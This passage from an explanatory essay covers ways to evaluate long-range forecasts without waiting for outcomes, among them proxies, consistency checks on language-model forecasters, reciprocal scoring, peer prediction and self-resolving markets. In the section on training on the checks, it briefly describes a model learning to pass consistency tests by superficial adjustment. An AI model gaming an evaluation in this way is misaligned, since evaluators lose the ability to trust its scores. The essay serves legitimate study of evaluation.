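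Rewarding a proxy can work poorly even when no one is being deceptive. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports that a surrogate index gave about the same estimate of a treatment's effect after one month as revenue did over 18 months. But when the researchers chose whom to treat directly from revenue in the first one to six months, they detected no improvement over existing practice. Short-term revenue had to be converted into a prediction of long-term revenue before it was a useful target.

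**Several proxies** are harder to distort than one. Athey and colleagues suggest measuring both clicks and time spent on the website, because a misleading headline raises clicks more easily than time spent. The employment adviser's contracts would look less impressive if the evaluator also checked wages and whether clients still had the job six months later. Extra measures can also capture routes to the final outcome that a single proxy misses, but they need careful weighting. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (2026) returned to the Californian job programme and found that adding earnings and welfare payments to the employment figures improved the prediction only with a statistical method that limits the weight on each measure, not with ordinary regression.

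Using more proxies doesn't help if they all miss the same harm. Checking patients' heart rhythm in three ways would not have revealed that the drugs in CAST were killing them.

**Undisclosed proxies** are harder for an adviser to target. An employment agency could reward first-year jobs but secretly check second-year wages, and an AI developer could keep some measures out of training and use them only for testing. This works best if the evaluator rarely acts on the hidden measure. If a developer tests 20 versions of a chatbot and always releases the one with the best hidden score, it is selecting for that score even though no version was trained on it. The best score will also be inflated by chance, on average by about 1.9 standard deviations of the measurement error if all 20 versions are equally good.

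**Later audits** compare the prediction with the final outcome, and can use a sample of people. In the employment example, following about 130 people with the advice and 130 without it for ten years would give an 80% chance of detecting that the true effect was −3 points rather than +12, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The evaluator should choose the sample at random at the start, because people who are easy to find ten years later may have done unusually well.

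An audit deters an adviser only if he faces a penalty for a bad result. Drugs with accelerated approval face such a penalty, since the FDA can withdraw those that fail their later trials. Of the 46 approvals that Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff followed, ten had been withdrawn and 29 had become regular approvals. Only 20 had shown longer survival or better quality of life, so at least nine drugs received regular approval without showing either. In some of these cases, the later trial had measured another proxy.

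## Testing whether forecasts contradict one another

An evaluator who has no outcomes to draw on, whether from past records, similar cases or early results, can still compare a forecaster's answers to related questions. If a hydrologist gives a 30% chance that a river will flood the town by 2036 and a 20% chance that it will do so by 2046, the town council can tell today, without knowing anything about rivers, that at least one of those numbers is wrong, because any flood by 2036 is also a flood by 2046.

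In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed using such contradictions to test AI systems whose answers people can't check. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup should give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. They tried four kinds of check on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, but GPT-4's totals were off by more than 20 points in about 11% of pairs. GPT-4 also sometimes predicted that a sporting record would get worse over time, which is impossible.

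### Five of the checks

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) extended the list to ten checks. The table shows five of them, with invented answers that would fail.

| Check | Rule | Answers that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 50% that the town floods by 2046, 60% that it doesn't |
| Paraphrase | The same question in other words gets the same answer | 20% that the river "floods the town", 35% that the town "is flooded by the river" |
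| Consequence | If one event implies another, the first can't be more likely | 30% for a flood by 2036, 20% for a flood by 2046 |
| Conditional probability | The chance of A, times the chance of B if A happens, equals the chance of both | 10% that the dam fails, 80% for a flood if it does, 20% for both |
| Expected evidence | The overall forecast is the weighted average of the forecasts for each case | 50% for a wet decade, 40% for a flood if it is wet and 10% if it isn't, 35% for a flood overall |

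Anyone can apply the first three by eye, but the last two take a little arithmetic. The fourth forecaster should have given 10% × 80% = 8% for both events, and the fifth should have given 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25% for a flood.

The evaluator has to ask the questions separately, because a person asked for the probabilities of an event and its opposite together will make them add up to 100% even if he knows nothing about the subject. The evaluator can put each question to a chatbot in a new conversation, but a human adviser remembers his earlier answers.

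Recommendations can contradict one another too. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then asked again with the suspects' criminal records changed. In 78 cases, the model refused bail at first but granted it when the record was made worse. We can tell that something is wrong in those cases without knowing the right decision in any of them.

### What a bettor could win

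Paleka and colleagues measure how bad a contradiction is by how much money a bettor could make from it. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to a flood and 60% to no flood, and treats each probability as the fair price of a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. A bettor can sell the forecaster both tickets for 60 cents each, pay out $1 on the winning one and keep 20 cents, whether or not there is a flood. Philosophers call such a set of bets a *Dutch book*. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a bettor can make one against a set of probabilities if and only if they are inconsistent.

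At fixed prices, the bettor could repeat the trade forever and win an unlimited amount. The measure therefore assumes a market in which prices move as she trades. If she moves the price of a ticket from *p* to *p*′, she earns

log *p*′ − log *p* if the event happens, and

log(1 − *p*′) − log(1 − *p*) if it doesn't.

The score is the largest profit she can guarantee. In the example, her best plan is to move both prices from 0.6 to 0.5. If the town floods, she loses log(0.6/0.5) ≈ 0.18 on the flood ticket and gains log(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.22 on the other. If it stays dry, she gains 0.22 on the flood ticket and loses 0.18 on the other. Either way she makes about 0.04.

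For any forecaster who gives *a* to an event and *b* to its opposite, the guaranteed profit is

−2 log(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*)).

| Event | Opposite | Sum | Guaranteed profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 101% | 0.0001 |
| 50% | 60% | 110% | 0.01 |
| 60% | 60% | 120% | 0.04 |
| 89% | 1% | 90% | 0.06 |

Paleka and colleagues count a score of 0.01 or more as a failure, so small differences between answers don't fail. The probabilities in the last row add up to 90%, which is no further from 100% than the total in the second row, but they score much worse. This is because a 1% chance of no flood means a flood is nearly certain, and an 89% chance of a flood doesn't support that.

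### Whether consistent models forecast better

To find out whether contradictions are related to accuracy, Paleka and colleagues tested eight language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. They took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and had AI generate 1,000 more from news articles. All the questions resolved between May and August 2024, after the models' training data ended. The researchers measured how much each model contradicted itself on groups of related questions and compared this with its Brier score on the original questions.

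The table gives the correlations for the betting measure. A positive number means that models with more contradictions were less accurate.

| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

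Scores on the conditional probability check correlated well with accuracy on both sets of questions. But the correlation of 0.92 is the highest of 40 that the paper gives for individual checks, across two sets of questions and two measures, so it probably overstates the link. Negation is the check a lay evaluator would be most likely to think of, but on the news questions the models that did better on it were, if anything, less accurate.

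Some of the link between consistency and accuracy comes from general ability, because better models tend to be more consistent and more accurate. The models' error rates on the academic test MMLU had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores on the two sets. All ten consistency checks together correlated only slightly more strongly, at 0.62 and 0.49. With so few models, the difference could easily be due to chance.

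### Removing the contradictions

If consistent models are more accurate, making a model more consistent might improve its forecasts. Paleka and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o mini. Their program generated related questions, collected the model's answers, and replaced its forecast with the price the bettor would have moved it to. The model became more consistent on the checks they had used for the repair, but neither its accuracy nor its consistency on other checks reliably improved.

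Fluri and colleagues had found something similar when they told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Its rate of serious negation failures fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its rate of paraphrase failures rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented election to show how removing a contradiction can make a forecast worse. A forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. The simplest way to remove the contradiction is to change both numbers to 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the change makes the first forecast wrong when it had been right. The combined squared error of the two forecasts falls in either case, but the only forecast that improves may be one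 that nobody needed.

A contradiction shows that at least one forecast is wrong, but not which one. The forecaster's reasoning may help identify it. Yuan and colleagues trained a second model to revise the forecasts for a group of related questions after reading the reasoning behind each one. The model learned from real outcomes as well as from contradictions. On 1,587 questions released between May and July 2026, it improved the Brier score of a forecaster built on GPT-5.1 from 0.152 to 0.138, or about 9%, and removed more than 80% of the contradictions. Without the written reasoning, the improvement was less than 3%. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent numbers removed every contradiction but also improved the score by less than 3%.

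This is more encouraging than the 2024 result, but it doesn't offer a way to improve forecasts without waiting for outcomes. The second model needed thousands of resolved questions to learn from, so anyone who used it on a forecast for 2060 would be assuming that what it learned from short-term forecasts also applies to long-term ones.

### Newer models

The 2024 study used models that are now several generations old, and the easier checks may no longer distinguish between the best models. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) scored models on whether they gave sensible probabilities to mutually exclusive outcomes and to events that imply one another, and most models did very well. Smaller models can still fail badly. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested Qwen3.8-27B on 480 pairs of opposite statements about short texts. They read its answers from the probabilities it gave to "yes" and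 "no" as its next word. In 196 pairs, its answer to both statements was "no". Its answers contradicted each other much less when they asked it to write a probability, so the result also depends on how the evaluator asks.

The closest thing to a replication on strong models is *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026). Andrews and Sarkar showed 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a share's last 60 daily returns and asked for the probabilities of 14 related events, such as the next day's return falling in a certain range. The models' ranking by contradictions nearly matched their ranking by Brier score (rank correlation 0.91). The most consistent model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from August 2025, which suggests that general ability isn't the whole explanation.

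That correlation rests on narrow evidence. All the questions were about share prices, and the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Some of the models had also finished training after the dates the questions covered, so their training data may have included some of the outcomes.

These studies compare models, but a lay evaluator usually has one adviser and wants to know which of the adviser's answers to distrust. *Latent Coherence*, a preprint by Potash (2026), comes closer to this situation. Seven models read short sets of invented records, such as several news sources' past reports, and estimated the chance that a new claim was true. In separate conversations, they estimated the chance that a source was careful, the chance that the claim was true if the source was careful, and the chance that it was true if the source was careless. By the expected-evidence rule, the average of the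 last two estimates, weighted by the chances that the source was careful or careless, should equal the first estimate. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the two figures differed by no more than two percentage points on average.

Because the records were invented, every question had a known correct probability. In all seven models, answers that contradicted the others more tended to be further from the truth, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because if two estimates of the same probability are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth. The correlation is still useful to an evaluator who doesn't know the truth, but she would have no simple rule for choosing between the direct and combined estimates. The direct estimate was usually worse for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the combined estimate was usually worse for Claude Haiku 5.5.

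### Checks on distant questions

Consistency checks work as well on forecasts about 2060 as on forecasts about next week, because they don't use the outcome. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 checks built from 900 questions that resolve by 2028. One group covers whether the space industry's yearly revenue will exceed $1 trillion by the end of 2027, and how the answer depends on which party wins the US House of Representatives in 2026. Once the questions resolve, researchers can see whether the models whose forecasts were most consistent in 2024 were also the most accurate at forecasting about four years ahead. Until then, the evidence linking consistency to accuracy in real forecasts comes from short-range questions.

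Andrews and Sarkar also asked about a share's return on a single day that was two, five or ten years away. The contradictions were three to four times as large as those for the next day, but no larger at ten years than at two.

To check the chatbot's forecasts for her retirement plan, Caitlyn Yingling could ask it in one conversation for the chance that a portfolio with 80% in stocks will be worth less in 2060 than she paid in. In another, she could ask for the chance that it will be worth at least that much. If the answers add up to 120%, she shouldn't rely on either. She should also leave out personal remarks. GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts contradicted one another more when Andrews and Sarkar added a note saying that the user had 10% of her savings in the company, and also when they added a remark that her phone battery was at 70%.

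### Consistent but wrong

If the two answers add up to 100%, Yingling has learned very little. Suppose someone treats every basic question about the future as the toss of a separate fair coin. He gives 50% to a flood, 50% to a recession, 25% to both and 75% to at least one. If he does the arithmetic correctly, he will pass all ten checks, though he knows nothing about rivers or the economy. Andrews and Sarkar give a more extreme example of a perfectly consistent forecaster, one who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%.

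Inconsistent forecasts can't all be right, but a good forecaster may still make them. Suppose the true chance of a flood is 10%. A hydrologist who gives 10% to a flood and 80% to no flood scores 0.02 on the betting measure and fails the test. Someone who gives 50% to each would pass the test, but the council would do far better to listen to the hydrologist.

The chess program Leela Chess Zero plays far better than any human. Fluri and colleagues tested it on positions without pawns, where turning or mirroring the board doesn't change who should win. Its evaluation usually stayed nearly the same, but in one case its estimate of a player's chances changed by 69%. A novice could see that this was a mistake, despite being a much weaker player than the program.

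### Training on the checks

Models that were never trained on consistency checks may pass them because they understand how events are related, which also helps them forecast. Once developers reward a model for passing, it can learn other ways to pass. It could work out the opposite question and make its two answers consistent, or move its forecasts towards the coin-tosser's. The checks would then become unreliable, as first-year jobs did once the employment adviser earned a bonus for them.

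In the 2024 repair experiment, consistency improved but accuracy did not. If every developer made the same repair, all the models would score well on those checks, and the scores would no longer help anyone choose between them. Yuan and colleagues also had a language model revise the forecasts without training it for the task. It removed every contradiction but made the Brier score 4% worse.

Paleka and colleagues suggest having an opponent search for new checks that a model is likely to fail. Yuan and colleagues rewarded accuracy on resolved questions as well as consistency. This discourages forecasts that are consistent but uninformative, though only on subjects where questions resolve soon enough.

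### Who writes the related questions

A consistency check is reliable only if it correctly identifies how its questions are logically related. "Will the river flood the town?" and "Will the town stay dry?" are not opposites, because heavy rain could soak the town without a flood. A forecaster who gives them 10% and 70% may be consistent, with the remaining 20% covering the chance that the town gets wet without a flood.

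Researchers need thousands of related questions, so they usually have AI systems write them. Paleka and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the questions and a language model to reject groups with the wrong logical structure. They reviewed samples themselves to improve the instructions, but mistakes could still get through. One sample question is titled as being about whether SpaceX will land people on Mars before 2030, but its detailed rules count any landing up to 31 December 2030. A forecaster who relied on the title in one version and the rules in another could seem to contradict themselves.

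Yuan and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write their questions and another language model check them. The checker rejected one of 1,581 pairs of opposite questions and 35 of 404 groups of questions meant to cover every possible outcome without overlap. The researchers then read 150 of the groups it had approved and found no errors, which suggests that at most about 2% contain errors. A lay evaluator can check a pair of opposites by reading both questions and asking whether both answers could be yes, or both no.

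## Scoring forecasts against other people's forecasts

A forecaster who passes every consistency check may still know nothing, so an evaluator also needs to compare the forecaster's answers with something external. If the outcome won't be known in time, she can use other people's forecasts. An organiser can also base forecasters' pay on this comparison, which gives them a reason to work carefully on questions that won't be resolved for decades. A prize payable in 2060 does little to motivate anyone today, and *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) adds that experts asked about a global catastrophe won't care much about a reward that arrives after it.

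### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose paying forecasters for predicting one another's predictions. The method has five steps:

1. The organiser recruits people with strong records on questions that have already resolved.
2. She divides them into two groups that can't communicate.
3. The members of each group research the question, share what they find and write down their own forecasts.
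4. The organiser works out the median forecast of each group.
5. She pays each forecaster according to how close his forecast came to the *other* group's median.

A forecaster who is scored against another group's forecasts, and who expects that group to be careful and well informed, has to predict what its members will conclude. His own conclusion after careful work is usually the best guide, so he does best to report it. The method therefore assumes that people who forecast well over a few months will also reason well about a distant outcome.

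### A test on questions with known answers

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as the oil price, the temperature in New York and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. For each quantity, participants gave a middle estimate and four other numbers to show how uncertain they were.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. The first competed for five $100 prizes for accuracy. The second competed for the same prizes, which went to those who came closest to the forecasts of a superforecaster panel. The third group's prizes were awarded by lottery. Separately, 17 superforecasters answered the same questions.

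The table shows the typical participant's error in standard deviations, where zero is the lottery group's average. Lower numbers are better.

| Basis for the prizes | Error of the middle estimate | Error of all five numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Real outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters' forecasts | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Real outcomes (superforecasters) | −0.87 | −0.82 |

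On the middle estimate, which the researchers had chosen in advance as their main measure, people scored against the superforecasters were about as accurate as people scored on outcomes (p = 0.40), and both groups beat the lottery group. On all five numbers, people scored against the superforecasters did somewhat worse than people scored on outcomes (p = 0.03), but their improvement over the lottery group was still about two thirds as large. The two groups spent about the same amount of time on the survey.

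Lehmann objects that this experiment didn't test the method as proposed. The superforecasters were competing for prizes based on real outcomes, so the participants were predicting the forecasts of people who were trying to predict the truth. In the proposed method, the two groups have only each other's forecasts to predict. Participants may also have assumed that superforecasters would be close to the truth and given their own best guess. The answers fit that explanation. For new COVID-19 cases in India, the superforecasters' median was about 75,000. The participants trying to match them had a median of about 122,000, close to the 118,000 from the group scored on outcomes.

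The experiment is therefore good evidence that people will work for a reward based on a trusted panel's forecasts, but much weaker evidence that two panels will find the truth when neither expects an outcome.

### Ranking pandemic policies

In the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues used the full method on a question whose answer nobody will ever observe. They asked two teams of about a dozen forecasters with excellent records how many Americans would die of COVID-19, first with no sudden change in policy and then under each of 13 policies or combinations of policies.

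A forecaster asked how many people will die *if* the government requires masks may give a high number because governments are more likely to require masks when deaths are rising. A reader might then conclude that masks cause deaths. Karger and colleagues avoided this by telling forecasters to assume that the policy took effect immediately and that everything else stayed the same. The difference from the baseline forecast is then an estimate of the policy's effect, which is what advice depends on.

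The forecasters worked alone for four days and then shared their reasoning within their teams for the rest of the two weeks. The teams ranked the policies similarly by how many lives they would save in 2020 (rank correlation 0.83). They expected a combination of required masks, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, and the median forecasts implied it would prevent more than 40,000 deaths that year. They expected a $20 billion prize for a vaccine to save almost none.

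Later studies of real policies match parts of this ranking, such as the small benefit from banning only gatherings of more than 50 people. Several found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders, though the orders they examined were often less strict than the one the forecasters considered.

The baseline forecasts could be checked against actual deaths, and they were too low. The forecasters' median for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, while the official count was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but the count had reached almost 317,000 by the end of September. These errors don't show that the ranking was wrong, because someone can underestimate an epidemic and still know which measures slow it. But a forecaster who matched the other team's median for 2021 could have earned a good bonus for a number that was far too low. Both teams drew on published epidemic models and news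 reports, so some of their agreement may have come from using the same sources.

### When honesty costs money

Suppose a hydrologist believes that a town has a 20% chance of flooding within twenty years, but expects the other group's median to be 5%. If her penalty is the squared distance from that median, she expects a penalty of (0.20 − 0.05)² = 0.0225 for answering honestly and none for answering 5%. She therefore does best to say 5%, and the town council doesn't learn her real estimate.

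She may also care about being right. In a model that Karger and colleagues use, a forecaster reports a weighted average of her own estimate and what she expects the others to say. If the prize matters three times as much to her as the truth, she will say

(1 × 20% + 3 × 5%) / 4 = 8.75%.

The model's forecasters are honest because each has one independent clue that is right on average, and no other information. Such a forecaster has no reason to think the others' average will differ from her own estimate, so both parts of the calculation give the same number. But the hydrologist thinks she knows which way the others are wrong.

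Some forecasters in the pandemic study seem to have faced this choice. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 said they had always reported exactly what they believed, and seven said they sometimes hadn't. Those seven estimated the average gap between their beliefs and their reports at about 15%.

Karger and colleagues reply that people with strong records have little reason to expect bias from others with equally strong records. This is less convincing on subjects where good forecasters have shared a mistake. For example, the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament nearly ruled out the Mathematical Olympiad result that AI later achieved. A participant who said 50% would have scored badly against the superforecasters' median, even though she would have been much closer to the truth.

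Private information causes a similar problem. Suppose the hydrologist believes 20% because she has read an obscure survey of the riverbed, and anyone who hasn't read it will say 5%. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the survey, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. She can then expect them to say 20% and safely say so herself. With a team of five, the chance that they all miss it is 59%, and her best answer is

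0.41 × 20% + 0.59 × 5% ≈ 11%.

Even in a large team, a person who finds the survey will hardly move the median forecast unless she persuades about half of her colleagues.

Forecasters can also agree on an answer because it is easy to reach. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who must say how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and who win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each person does best by choosing whatever number the others choose. If everyone knows that one of the three always does the serious work, and that serious work leads everyone to the same answer, the other two have to do it as well to win.

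Forecasters scored against one another's forecasts therefore tend to converge on the truth when they have similar evidence, expect one another to study it properly and have no obvious easier answer to settle on. Otherwise, they can easily converge on a published official figure, a round number or a textbook rule. For a question about retirement in 2060, for example, there are plenty of textbook rules they could settle on.

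Lehmann gives an example from a game in which two strangers label the same picture and score if their labels match. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx" than "Iberian lynx", because her partner probably can't tell one species of lynx from another. Her answer is true but leaves out what only she knew, and an evaluator consults experts mainly for that kind of knowledge.

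### Rewarding surprising agreement

*Peer prediction*, an older method, is meant to remove the advantage of giving the conventional answer. Suppose everyone initially thinks that 5% of towns like this one are at serious risk. Two hydrologists separately survey the town, and each survey gives the right answer, "risky" or "safe", 80% of the time.

If the first hydrologist's survey says "risky", the chance that the town really is at risk rises from 5% to about 17%. The chance that her colleague's survey also says "risky" is then

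0.17 × 0.8 + 0.83 × 0.2 ≈ 30%.

If the council pays them for giving the same answer, she should ignore her survey and say "safe", which has a 70% chance of matching.

Peer prediction instead turns her answer into a forecast of her colleague's answer. If she says "risky", the council records a 30% chance that he will say "risky". If she says "safe", it records a 21% chance that he will say "risky", which is the correct figure for someone whose survey says "safe". The council then scores the forecast against his actual answer, using the Brier score. Because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, she expects the best score if she reports her survey honestly, provided he does the same.

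The council has to know the 5% and the 80% to set this up, which is hard without expertise. The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Prelec introduced in 2004, removes this requirement by also having people predict how others will answer.

Both methods can reward collusion. In the example, two honest hydrologists can expect Brier scores of about 0.18. Without visiting the river, they could agree to always say "safe" and each get a much better score of 0.21² ≈ 0.04.

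Gao and colleagues tested peer prediction in 2014. As Lehmann describes the experiment, players whose pay depended on each other's reports soon settled on false reports that paid more. Players on a fixed wage told the truth more often. Cheating was easy in this game because people played many rounds and could see what each combination of answers would pay. They could also tell the truth easily, since they only had to repeat a clue they had been given. Peer-based pay may compare better with a fixed wage when finding the truth takes work.

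An experiment by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee supports that. Participants guessed which of two boxes was correct, and could do extra unpaid tasks to get more clues. People who bet on the real answer did extra tasks most often, people whose bets depended on other participants' answers did them less often, and people on a fixed wage did them least often. Those who did more tasks generally guessed better.

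These methods are also hard to explain. Many researchers tell participants that honest answers will earn the most, without describing the calculation. Lehmann finds that this promise reliably makes people more truthful, but that it would work just as well if the researchers never did the calculation. It also stops working once people realise that it isn't always true. After reviewing more than 25 methods, he concludes that there is still too little evidence to recommend them for use in science, policy or business.

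Agreement with others may be more useful for choosing forecasters than for paying them. Lehmann describes a study of two past forecasting tournaments by Atanasov and colleagues. They scored forecasts on resolved questions against the outcomes, and forecasts on unresolved questions by how close they were to other people's forecasts. The combined score was better at predicting which forecasters would be accurate than a score based on resolved questions alone, and its advantage was largest when few questions had resolved. But closeness to others predicted accuracy very well in one tournament and poorly in the other, and nobody has explained why.

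### Markets that settle on a later forecast

In an ordinary prediction market, traders are paid when the event happens or fails to happen. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, design a market that can pay them without an outcome:

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts and adds her own.
2. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last.
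3. The last forecast serves as the yardstick. Earlier forecasters earn money if they moved the market towards it and lose money if they moved it away.
4. The last few forecasters receive a fixed fee instead.

If a forecaster moves the probability from *p* to *q* and the last forecast is *r*, she earns

*r* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *r*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

Suppose the market is at 10% and the hydrologist moves it to 20%. She earns about 0.09 if the last forecast is 25% and loses about 0.08 if it is 5%.

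The last forecaster is a better yardstick than a random colleague because he has seen everyone else's forecasts. But those include the hydrologist's, so she might try to mislead him. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example in which a forecaster believes an event has a 49% chance but reports 99%. The next person knows almost nothing about the event, so he believes her and also reports about 99%. If his forecast is the yardstick, she earns more than if she had told the truth, because two matching forecasts score better near 99% than near 49%.

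If enough people with information of their own come between a forecaster and the last one, their evidence outweighs any lie she tells. The last few forecasters don't have enough people after them, so they receive a fixed fee. How many people it takes depends on how much each of them knows. If each has a survey that is right 80% of the time, then by the paper's formula 21 later surveys are enough to guarantee that she expects the last forecast to be within one percentage point of her own belief, whatever she says. If the surveys are right only 60% of the time, it takes 149. Fewer can be enough to make honesty her best choice when she has only a few believable lies to choose from.

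Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that:

- forecasters are perfectly rational, care only about their average winnings, and know this about one another
- they start from the same beliefs about how likely the event is and how the evidence relates to it
- different evidence always leads to a different forecast, so later forecasters can work out what earlier ones knew
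- their evidence is conditionally independent
- everyone's evidence is worth something, but nobody's is close to conclusive.

Real people forecasting 2060 would violate most of these assumptions. Economists interpret the same century of share prices differently, so they don't start from the same beliefs. Their evidence isn't independent either, because they all rely on those prices. The design also has an equilibrium in which everyone repeats the same number regardless of what they know, which it makes unattractive by paying nothing to people who don't change the market's forecast.

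Srinivasan and colleagues say their design still needs testing with real people. Lehmann describes two experiments with simpler markets that paid traders based on the market's own later prices. In one, people estimated the share of black balls in an urn, and the market was as accurate as an ordinary one. However, many participants failed a test on the rules, so they may have traded as if the real answer would decide their winnings. In the other, which had 78 participants, such markets did slightly worse than an ordinary one.

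### Markets that settle on evidence

A council can't tell from a market price why traders expect a flood. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes paying traders for evidence as well as for forecasts. Its main example is a market on which of two language models is better at some task. Each piece of evidence is a test question with its answer, and the market closes once traders have submitted a set number of them. A lottery then picks the winning model, with better odds for the one that did better on the submitted questions.

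Traders who submit good evidence earn something even if they leave the forecast unchanged, and they earn more when the market is uncertain. The lottery discourages them from holding back evidence that would hurt their bets, because one person's evidence can change the odds only slightly.

The lottery also makes the result less informative. Suppose one trader holds a tenth of all the evidence, and the organiser wants to stop him from shifting either model's chance of winning by more than five percentage points. Under Hossain and colleagues' formula, a model that answers every question correctly would win only 73% of the time against one that answers every question wrongly. The researchers reply that the organiser can ignore the lottery result and look at the evidence itself.

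This may be the most useful feature for a lay evaluator, because she can check some pieces of evidence herself or ask a specialist to, which she can't do with a bare probability. Hossain and colleagues would have a language model reject false or irrelevant submissions, and traders could stake money on a challenge. For a forecast about 2060, the market could at best establish which side today's evidence favours.

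### Predicting a later evaluation

An organiser can score forecasts against a more reliable standard by paying for thorough evaluations of a few claims. Suppose a council has 100 claims about flood risk and a panel of specialists who need a week to investigate each one. Forecasters state the probability that the panel would endorse each claim. The council then picks ten claims at random, has the panel investigate them, and scores the forecasters on those ten.

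Forecasters have to take all 100 claims seriously because they don't know which ten the council will check. Checking only ten cuts every expected Brier penalty to a tenth, so the honest forecast still has the lowest expected penalty. The council can multiply the payments by ten to keep the stakes the same, although luck will then affect each forecaster's earnings more. Lehmann similarly argues that researchers could honestly forecast whether ten scientific studies will replicate as long as there is a chance that someone will repeat at least one of them.

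Under this method, unlike reciprocal scoring, forecasters gain nothing by agreeing among themselves on an easy answer, because the panel does its own investigation. The council also gets a forecast for the 90 claims that it can't afford to investigate. But the panel has to pick its claims at random, after the forecasts are made. If it always picked the claims that were easiest to settle, forecasters could neglect the rest.

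The hydrologist still faces a milder form of her problem. If she believes a claim but expects the panel to reject it, she will score best by predicting the rejection. The method saves specialists' time, but because it rewards matching the panel, the forecasts can be only as good as the panel's conclusions, and a panel that meets this year can't know what will happen in 2060 either.

### When the forecasters are AI systems

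AI systems make all of these methods cheaper. A developer could run two teams of 50 AI forecasters on thousands of long-range questions in an afternoon, then train a model on the scores.

But models trained on similar data may agree for reasons unrelated to the truth. Large teams protect against missing information only if their members search independently. If fifty people each have an independent 10% chance of finding the riverbed survey, at least one of them will almost certainly find it. Fifty copies of one model, using the same search terms and trusting the same websites, will tend to all find it or all miss it. If they always did, the chance of the whole team missing it would be 90%, compared with 0.5% for the fifty people. And if most copies missed the survey, a copy that found it would score better by ignoring it, because its forecast is scored against theirs.

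Copies of one model could also give the same easy answer without communicating. If developers rewarded a model for matching a panel of these copies, they would train it to give the answer that similar models most readily produce. Using models from different companies would help only to the extent that those models make different mistakes.

A developer can test for this by mixing in questions that will resolve soon, without telling the forecasters which ones they are. If the two teams agree as closely when they are both wrong as when they are both right, their agreement about 2060 is very weak evidence that their forecasts are accurate.

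## Independent checks by rival experts and other AI systems

An evaluator can also examine the forecast itself, including its sources and the reasoning behind the number, or ask a second expert or another AI system to do so. None of them knows the outcome yet, so they can check only the parts of the forecast that can already be verified.

### What can be checked now

Suppose a hydrologist gives a town a 20% chance of flooding within twenty years. She reports that the river flooded the town centre three times in the past century, that a dam built since the last flood holds back much of the water, and that storms are getting heavier.

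A careful layperson can check a good deal of this. The town's records show whether there were three floods, and anyone can find out when the dam opened. If the report cites a study of rainfall, she can see whether the study covers this region. She can ask how often towns below similar dams have flooded. She can also do the arithmetic. Three floods in 100 years is about 3% a year, and at that rate the chance of at least one flood in twenty years would be

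1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 46%.

To arrive at 20%, the hydrologist must believe that the yearly risk has fallen to about 1.1%. She must therefore think the dam has lowered the risk much more than heavier storms have raised it.

The forecast depends mainly on that judgement, which the layperson can't check. Another hydrologist could accept every fact in the report, give more weight to the storms and say 40%, without making a mistake anyone could point to. A specialist could narrow the disagreement by modelling the dam, but would still have to make assumptions about future storms.

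Caitlyn Yingling is in a similar position. She can look up her fund's fees and past returns and check the chatbot's compound interest calculations. But the case for holding 80% in stocks depends largely on how closely the next 34 years will resemble the past century, which she can't check.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

Checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 × 97 works. A mathematician may need years to find a proof that a colleague can follow line by line in a week. A person who can't write software can still run a program and see whether it does what she wanted.

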